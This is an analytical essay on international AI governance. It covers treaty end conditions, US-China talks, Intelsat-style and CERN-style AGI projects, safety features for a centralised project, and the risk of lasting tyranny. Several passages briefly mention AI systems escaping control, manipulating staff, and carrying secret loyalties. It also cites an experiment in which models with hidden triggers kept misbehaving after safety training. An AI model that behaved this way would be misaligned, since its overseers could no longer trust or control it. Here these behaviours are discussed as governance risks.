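In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, reviewed arms and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate. They are little help in deciding when an AI treaty should end, because none of them names a goal whose achievement would end it. Their provisions on ending mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

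Finke rates seven possible approaches by four standards. The first two are accuracy, meaning that an approach's condition is met only when the danger has fallen, and verifiability, meaning that there is no doubt about whether the condition has been met. The other two are how much freedom the approach leaves each state and how well it has worked in earlier treaties.

| When the limits relax | Accuracy | Verifiability | States' freedom | Precedent |
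|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| When AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| When the world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
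| On conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke thinks accuracy matters most, which favours waiting until the world is better prepared. But someone has to decide when that is. A council of experts might weigh the risks differently from the governments it advised, and companies eager to resume work would try to satisfy the wording of any test rather than its purpose. One team paid people to try to get forbidden answers out of an AI system. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions in 3,000 hours, but when the team opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have relaxed a treaty's limits too soon.

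Someone who wanted the limits to stay could exploit a rule based on incidents by causing one on purpose. A few years without incidents under strict limits would also be weak evidence of what might happen if the limits were lifted.

Finke recommends a treaty that would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If states couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, so members would have time to react if an outsider started one.

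Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, whereas under Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to relax them. A country that doubts the danger would therefore be more willing to sign Finke's five-year plan. Five years may be far too short if alignment proves as difficult as Scher and colleagues fear, but a five-year treaty would still serve their purposes better than one that nobody signs.

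### An inspection agency or a ban

Other proposals are less detailed. Robinson and Üzümcü favour an inspection agency that would let developers continue under supervision, and The Elders have called for an international safety body since May 2023. Andrea Miotti (2026), who also helped write the MAGIC proposal, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence now rather than wait for "another warning shot".

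Nuclear inspectors know how much missing plutonium is cause for concern, regardless of its intended use, but no one knows the equivalent figure for AI. Scher and colleagues object to licensing for a related reason. They argue that no one, including regulators, yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so a licence would approve the risk without reducing it.

That argument is strong against licensing superintelligence itself, but much weaker against an agency that starts with today's systems. A ban also needs a limit that inspectors can check, and Scher and colleagues counted operations instead because they couldn't measure danger directly. Their ban would require the registers and inspectors that an agency would set up anyway. Far more countries would probably join an agency, since they would give up less. The main danger is that governments would treat the agency's existence as proof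 that they had dealt with the problem.

### Would great powers bind themselves?

Adam Thierer objects that many nations would never give up a capability their adversaries are advancing. His objection applies to every version of these plans, but it is wrong as a general rule about great powers. The Washington Naval Treaty made the leading navies scrap dozens of large warships. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, and in 1991 they agreed to cuts that took more than four thousand nuclear warheads out of service on each side. In the 1990s states banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had made much use of them.

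But most of these agreements between great powers didn't last. Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty, the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons has expired. Great powers seem willing to accept limits for ten to thirty years, provided they can check each other's compliance and don't feel they are falling behind. They also gave up little economically by scrapping warheads, whereas limiting AI may mean giving up a great deal.

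Rendall and colleagues argue that governments have a selfish reason not to race to build superintelligence. A race, they say, leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions, and the winner gains nothing if it loses control of the system. On this view, the United States and China would each be safer if neither raced.

An example with made-up numbers shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a country scores 100 if it builds superintelligence first and stays in control of it, 20 if its rival does, and 0 if humans lose control. If both hold off, each scores 80, since they avoid the danger but miss some of the benefits. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but their haste makes the risk of losing control 10 percentage points higher than if only one raced.

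| Risk of losing control if one country races alone | Both hold off | Race while the rival holds off | Hold off while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 18 | 48 |
| 30% | 80 | 70 | 14 | 36 |

When the risk is 10%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and score 48, although both would score 80 if they held off. This is the situation Thierer expects, where a treaty can survive only if cheats are likely to be caught and punished. The incentives change at a risk of 20%, and when the risk is 30%, a country that trusts its rival to hold off has no reason to cheat. It still races if it thinks the rival is racing, so it needs inspectors to confirm that the rival is holding off.

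Governments' decisions depend on how large they believe the risk is, and many officials don't believe it is high. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Some who take it seriously might still gamble, like those who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. So the argument about racing answers Thierer only if leaders accept that the danger is large, and for now it is mainly a reason to try to persuade them.

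The race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is partly imaginary, which may make a treaty easier to reach. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to get there first, and they cite a researcher who traces almost all the talk of such a race to people associated with the United States. The US government has also let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, and China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States already was.

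The United States, as the leader, also has more to give up. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would end the American lead, and they estimate that a pause by the United States alone would give the world only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits would work in the long run, because better methods would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They have more hope for shared safety research, which needs much less trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a rogue Soviet officer to launch one. Rival states today likewise have no interest in each other losing control of their AI.

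### What states have agreed to so far

The UN has been active on AI governance but has created few obligations. Its scientific panel can advise but can't make rules. In July 2026, governments met companies, academics and civil society groups in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two days of talks described in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Taking part did not commit anyone to limits on AI.

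In September the subject dominated the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. A candidate for UN Secretary-General wanted AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), consider the choice of the next Secretary-General critical. The Secretary-General can bring governments together and put pressure on them, but cannot bind them.

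Heads of AI companies also used the September meetings to ask for international cooperation. Earlier in the year, as Finke notes, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said they would prefer a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. A company can sincerely want rules for everyone while refusing to slow down alone, and asking for such rules requires little sacrifice. The commitments that companies and governments made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 were voluntary. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, considers self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

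The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination. But in the institute's statement, Aguirre (2026) added that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

The talks between the United States and China matter more, since no limit could work without both countries. In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control.

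Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further and said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's report on the talks (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released afterwards. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement, and it is unclear whether "involved" means that a person makes the decision or is only shown it.

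Trump's position has shifted. Early in November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (2026). The draft treaty would be among the most robust forms of regulation. A president who wanted to sign it would also need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it as a formal treaty.

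Scher and colleagues describe six stages that might lead from the present to their full agreement and beyond. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would sign a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and start tracking chips. In the second, the two governments would set up secure lines between officials and tell each other about large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only in the third and fourth stages.

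By that measure, the two governments have started on parts of the first two stages and completed neither. The incident channel is the most useful thing they have, because officials could use it in a crisis even if they disagreed about superintelligence. Advance notice of large training runs would be a sensible next step. This would not limit the runs, but each side's intelligence services could check the other's declarations and learn how much of the other's AI work they can see.

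## Should one international project build the most advanced AI?

A treaty limit has to hold back every developer at once. Some people would rather stop all developers except one, which several governments would control. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed such a project, a consortium called MAGIC. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI.

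A developer without rivals has no reason to skip safety tests in order to finish first. It can also stop for a few months if its systems start doing something alarming, which is hard for a company with a competitor just behind it. And it should be easier to guard one set of model weights than five. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief with enough chips could run a stolen copy.)

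The first two benefits depend on the project having no rivals, because a joint laboratory would be just another competitor if others were free to keep developing advanced AI.

### The satellite precedent

The most detailed recent plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's origins to April 1961, when the Soviet Union put the first man in space and President Kennedy asked aides how to win the space race. The United States was ahead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries, and a system imposed by Washington would have been poor propaganda. It also wanted to stop the telephone giant AT&T from building a system that served only rich countries.

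In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on the satellite network. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed temporary agreements that set up Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1%. A cap on newcomers' votes guaranteed that the American share would not fall below 50.5%.

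So the United States could block any decision, but it needed other members' votes to pass some of them. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% of the votes on top of its own, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so Europe could delay those decisions but not stop them. In practice, members agreed unanimously on most things.

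Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The allies had accepted American control partly because the first agreements were temporary. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, took management away from COMSAT and capped the American vote at 40%.

This is good evidence that a country with a large lead in a technology will sometimes share control of it, and quickly, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could count on having more bargaining power later. A lead in AGI might grow instead, which would leave the allies little to bargain with when they renegotiated. AGI would also matter far more to armies than a telephone satellite did. On the other hand, the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips to build AI,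 whereas it could have built the satellites without allied technology.

### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill turned this history into a plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but calls his proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The piece is one of several notes in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which Forethought calls work in progress on a line of research it doesn't currently plan to continue. The plan is based on the idea that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

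The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later as an ordinary member. He admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

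| Who holds the equity | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would eventually build superintelligence. Members would promise not to train models with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval, a limit a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The plan would probably bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would gladly accept in return for a developer that can stop and start development.

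A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably kept to the same limit and didn't attack members. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the equity. The eight smaller founders, which include New Zealand with its population of about five million, would average 1.9% each.

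MacAskill suggests that the United States would join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China. He accepts that such threats seem far-fetched today, but thinks they would be less so if leaders believed superintelligence was close. However, he also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, in which case they would give up much less to get a deal.

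### Who could pass or block a decision

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on the instructions that shape its values. This table assumes all equity carries votes.

| Who votes in favour | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
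|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders, no one else | 67% | Passes | Just passes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | Passes | Fails, with only one founder in favour |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States could therefore block any decision and pass ordinary ones alone. Any four of the other founders could block a major decision, even with less than a tenth of the votes between them. They could do this only because of the rule about founders, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out. Under that draft, the United States could override all eight other founders with support from countries that joined later.

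The treaty text has another gap, because companies can own shares but can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions by itself. It could also do so at the start, before any of the 23% had been sold, if unsold shares didn't count. Restoring the rule about founders would fix both problems, and any real negotiation should start there.

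The plan also has physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and every founding country's leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and split them between the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds agreed.

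These safeguards are better than a promise, but splitting the weights protects stored copies of the model much better than running ones. Chips normally need the weights in readable form to run a model, so a host government might copy them while the model was running. It might also cut the cables that carry a shutdown signal. A safer design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received fresh permission from several countries, though a government that had months of unsupervised access to the hardware might get around that too.

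### A project that becomes a government

Voting rules matter so much here because the first AGI project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it, as MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*.

If people can make AGI obey instructions, someone has to decide whose instructions it obeys, and the project's board is the obvious candidate. If AGI then quickly designs better AI, the project could have superintelligence while everyone else is far behind. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage their AI projects. Nobody could force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

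MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, and the argument fails if progress is gradual or competitors catch up quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. Even a false belief in such dominance may cause trouble. Rendall and colleagues warn that the hope of global dominance could set off intense competition between the United States and China, and a project that might come to rule the world would give China a strong reason to build its own.

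A coalition is in one way more dangerous than a company, because a government can seize a company that grows too powerful, but few countries could stop a coalition that included the United States and most of the chip industry. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies, because its members could restrain a partner that turned authoritarian. They want the arrangement to be temporary, and the draft treaty would replace it within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. They would also fix each country's votes in advance, so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

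They don't think a world democracy would be much better than a coalition. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. That may be a reasonable way to count the variety of moral views, but people outside the coalition would still be ruled by a government they couldn't vote out, even if somebody similar represented their views.

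A footnote in the essay estimates how much safety a coalition adds. Suppose that at any time there is a 20% chance that a democratic country's leader has authoritarian aims. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four leaders control it and all must agree, the risk is 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

This assumes that the leaders' aims are independent, which is doubtful. Democracies share wars, recessions and political fashions, and leaders copy each other. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all four have the same aims, good or bad, and a 70% chance that their aims are independent. The danger is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.0016, or about 6%, nearly forty times the figure in the footnote.

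| Leaders who must all agree | Aims independent | 10% chance of shared aims | 30% chance of shared aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

A coalition still cuts the danger by more than two-thirds, but expanding it from four countries to nine adds almost no protection if their politics change together. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that designers should worry most about several safeguards failing for the same reason.

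The larger problem is that the Intelsat plan wouldn't require all the leaders to agree. The United States would have a simple majority, so the chance that someone with authoritarian aims controls ordinary decisions is 20%, the same as with no coalition. That figure covers only one president. If five presidents held office in turn, each with an independent 20% chance of authoritarian aims, the chance that at least one had them would be 67%. For major decisions, the American president and at least five of the other eight leaders would need to have authoritarian aims. The chance of that is about 0.2% if their aims are independent, and 6% if there is a 30% chance that they all share the same aims.

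None of these figures is the probability of a dictatorship, because courts, legislatures and the project's own engineers might stop a leader who wanted one, and leaders with ordinary aims might give in to threats or bribes. But the calculation does show that the list of major decisions needs to be long. For example, hiring the security staff looks routine, but an aspiring dictator would care about it a great deal.

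### Other ways to organise the work

Governments could also take inspiration from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several things a "CERN for AI" might do, such as lending computing power to any large research project or working only on AI safety. According to the paper, an international laboratory would probably face fewer doubts about its legitimacy than a national or corporate one, especially if its members represented every region.

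Most people who use the phrase "CERN for AI" today don't want a monopoly. In a pledge quoted in *CERN for AI*, by the think tank CFG, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used CERN as a model for pooling Europe's resources and becoming a leader in AI. CFG estimates in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a competitive laboratory would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips". Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* criticises the Commission for borrowing CERN's name without its treaty or its independence from industry. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case for a single independent centre, as does a group of scholars around the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi, according to Unibo Magazine. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), the mathematician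 Dimitris Koukoulopoulos calls on scientists to respond together to AI's successes in mathematics.

These may be good ideas for science or for Europe's economy, but they wouldn't end a race to AGI, and a successful European laboratory would add a competitor. CERN's founding treaty also requires it to publish its results, which would be reckless for a laboratory with dangerous models. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that people who want to reduce the risks should say so openly and campaign for agreed red lines and an inspection agency. That is a fair criticism of anyone who backs a CERN for AI mainly as a safety measure.

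Bostrom has proposed "open global investment", which would change much less. Companies would keep building AI under safety rules set by their host government, probably the United States, but anyone in the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom thinks it could work because it relies on ordinary property law, suits the people now in power and could start within months. A rival government that owned part of the winning company would also have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

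Critics doubt that the United States could convince foreigners that it would never seize such a company. Bostrom replies that investors still buy American bonds, but a government has far more to gain by seizing a superintelligence than by defaulting on a bond. The researcher Wei Dai objects that the scheme would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing existential risk. Bostrom answers that it might be wrong to punish people financially, after the fact, for following the present system's incentives, and that moral criticism is a better tool. He also calls the scheme temporary and agrees it is a poor fit for anyone who wants a pause.

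A single government could also take over AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, would rather have the state act as a referee than own the companies. Nationalisation would put elected officials in charge, but only those of one country, and it would make the government both developer and regulator.

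The table sets these options against the Intelsat plan. It draws partly on MacAskill's own comparison, which covers the American, private and UN options.

| Arrangement | Racing | Legitimacy | Security | Abuse of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Ends at home, may grow with China | Weak abroad | Strong | One government controls everything |
| Intelsat for AGI | Ends among members, but China may stay out | Better, though the founders are mostly rich countries | Strong, but more governments could leak | Allies can block major decisions |
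| Regulated private companies | Continues within the rules | Depends on trust in the regulator | Several targets to protect | Companies and government check one another |
| UN-led project | Ends if every country joins | Strongest | Hard with staff from so many countries | Authoritarian states get a say |
| CERN-like laboratory | Continues unless others must stop | Strong among members | Poor if it publishes its work | Small unless it has a monopoly |
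| Open global investment | Continues, with less reason for sabotage | Open to anyone with money | Much as for private companies | Owners and host government check each other |

A UN project would have the best claim to act for everyone, but it would be the hardest to set up, and a deadlock in the Security Council could paralyse it. MacAskill prefers the smaller coalition mainly because it is more feasible. He admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. This is a serious concession, because ending the race is one of the main reasons for a single project.

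### One developer or several?

Rose Hadshar and her colleague Tom Davidson had earlier examined the case for merging Western projects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found it very unclear whether merging would be good, but their best guess was that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

Competitors have engineers who understand the technology and a motive to expose each other's misconduct. A single project would leave fewer outsiders able to discover that somebody had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to a small group. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems widely and cheaply. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself, leaving everybody else much weaker. Designers could give a single project checks and balances, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring those checks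 once it was powerful enough. Competition is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions, because a company that ignores its competitors loses customers.

They also doubt that merging would improve safety much. It would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could slow that race too, and companies sometimes compete to look responsible. Pooling the West's chips might give it a bigger lead over China and more time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects, blockading Taiwan or trying harder to steal the model weights. A single project would be harder to steal from, but thieves would have much more reason to try.

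The case for one developer is stronger if AI is very hard to control. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of building a system that escapes, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single developer. The advantage disappears if all five use the same flawed methods, because they would then succeed or fail together. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of an AI takeover below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and they acknowledge that a higher figure could reverse their conclusion.

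Adam Thierer objects to central control on broader grounds. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that every technological revolution brings the same calls for governments to manage or own the new technology in the name of safety, jobs or fairness. The pattern is a reason to be suspicious of these calls, but it is weak evidence that they are wrong, since governments took control of nuclear weapons and few people think they should have left them to the market.

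A commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's essay wanted governments to support training spread across many people's computers, so that no one could control the resulting AI. This approach would give the most protection against a dictator but the least against a terrorist, and it would make a pause almost impossible to enforce.

There are options in between. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell its models. To limit the leading company's advantage, governments could also require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Another note in Forethought's series suggests restricting only the most dangerous AI abilities, especially automating AI research, and promoting useful ones such as forecasting.

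For now, several regulated developers look like a better choice than a single project. A project the United States might accept would give it a majority and probably exclude China, which would concentrate power without ending the most important race, the one between those two countries. A single project would look better if China agreed to join, or if strong evidence emerged that advanced AI was very hard to control. MacAskill is more confident in the value of preparing a good design than in the project itself. That seems right, because governments might create one in a hurry after a disaster.

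### Making a single project safer

A country might also create a centralised AGI project without allies. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project is wise, but proposes seven ways to make it less dangerous.

The first is to tell leaders about problems quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The project would also have an emergency channel like the one American intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, that channel cut the delivery time for critical messages from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff could also challenge a decision anonymously through a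 representative.

Second, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. They would go through a designated colleague who had no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. This would give a saboteur some power, but losing an hour of training would do much less harm than letting a system escape.

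The third feature is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project from going further. At set points, such as before training and before staff first used a model, the teams would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and the board would need more than a simple majority to approve. In the Manhattan Project, a panel of four physicists could only advise. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A president who had promised to beat China would find a pause hard to accept.

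The remaining features are an audit team, a separate team to estimate risks, a division to follow rivals and prepare for diplomatic crises, a programme to develop ways of verifying treaties, and limits on letting AI do the project's research. The verification programme seems especially valuable. If the project found that AGI was too dangerous to build, the United States would need a way to check that China had stopped too, and by then it would be too late to start developing one.

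All seven are better at preventing accidents than abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the proposal's scope and deliberately keeps the board out of decisions about using AI against other countries. An international project could adopt nearly all of these features, but it would also need a body that could refuse an order from its largest shareholder.

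## Could a central authority become a lasting tyranny?

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* that separate states, though always close to war, were better than a merger under one power. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He preferred a peace in which rival states kept one another in balance.

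Kant therefore expected a world despotism to be dreadful but not to last. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that it might last a very long time.

### Why a world dictatorship might last

Caplan writes about totalitarian regimes, which used terror to try to change how people think and behave and killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The worst of them were fairly short-lived. Hitler ruled for just over twelve years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief, and he thinks luck explains a lot of why these were.

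The Nazis faced no serious opposition at home, and it took a world war to remove them. Stalin and Mao were very secure even while millions of their people starved. Their Communist systems changed when new leaders weren't willing to carry on as before. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's reforms got out of control.

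According to Caplan, such leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can easily overthrow it. But the officials of a totalitarian world state would have no better system to look at, and the state could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

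A simple model shows how much the chance of recovering from tyranny matters. Suppose that each decade a free society has some chance of falling into tyranny, and a tyranny has some chance of ending. All the inputs below are made up, but the first row might describe one country with free neighbours, and the other two might describe a world authority with nobody outside it.

| Chance per decade of falling into tyranny | Chance per decade of escaping it | Chance of being in tyranny after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
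|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9% |

A country with neighbours can fall into tyranny and later recover, but for a world authority with no neighbours the risk builds up, and after a thousand years the world is more likely than not to be living under a tyrant. The authority in the last row is ten times harder to corrupt. It is less likely than the single country to be a tyranny after a century but more likely after a thousand years, and its tyranny would cover the whole world. The risk therefore depends on how long an authority lasts as well as how well its founders design it.

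Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesses, and they don't fit well with his statement in the same chapter that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, the overall risk should be above 12.5%. His 5% implies that the chance of all countries merging is no more than about one in five. Perhaps he was thinking of a looser world government that left its members nominally independent.

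The 25% figure is far above the break-even figure of about 5% in the earlier worked example, but it refers to a complete merger of the world's countries, which is a much bigger step than creating an agency to inspect data centres. Caplan uses the environment as an example of how an agency might lead to such a merger. In his scenario, governments tire of negotiating one treaty per problem, so they sign a general one and put economic pressure on countries that stay out. Environmental policy affects the whole economy, so the new agency ends up doing much of what national governments used to do. An agency with power over computing could grow in the same way.

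Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than separate countries do. Caplan agreed that any world government would start out democratic, but replied that if it turned totalitarian, no free countries would be left outside it. Bostrom also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subdue the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would let other countries catch up before that happened.

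A tyranny might also be bad at preventing catastrophes, which is what the authority was created to do. People under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan grants that these regimes can do well against a danger they take seriously.

### What AI could add

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce the wealth that funds the regime. Any of these groups can refuse. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity connected with effective altruism, describes how AI could remove this check. It draws largely on research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

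A military coup normally fails if enough soldiers refuse to take part, but automated weapons might follow any order from whoever controlled them, whether a president, a general or a hacker. An elected leader could use AI to watch and arrest opponents. People inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve customers while working for a few individuals. As evidence that this may be possible, 80,000 Hours cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave when given a hidden trigger, and found that standard safety training didn't always remove the behaviour.

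In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) adds an economic argument. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, but a leader with enough AI workers could carry out projects on that scale without persuading anyone that they were a good idea. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because citizens work and pay taxes, and that reason would disappear if AI companies paid most of the taxes. If AI began to improve itself quickly, one developer might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up, contrary to what Caplan expected in 2008.

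Much of this is speculative, as Hadshar acknowledges. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, competitors may keep up with the leader, and AI might help citizens organise. A dictator would also need AI that reliably obeyed, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for systems much more capable than today's.

Cheap surveillance may be less important than it looks. Caplan pointed out that the later Soviet leaders kept their country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the main threat to such regimes came from secret doubters in the ruling party, so he worried more about brain scans that could expose them, or medicine that could keep a dictator alive forever. He also thought it mattered who controlled a technology. If cheap genetic tests could predict personality, he would lower his estimate of the risk from 5% to 3% if parents could use them freely, but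 raise it to 10% if governments regulated them heavily.

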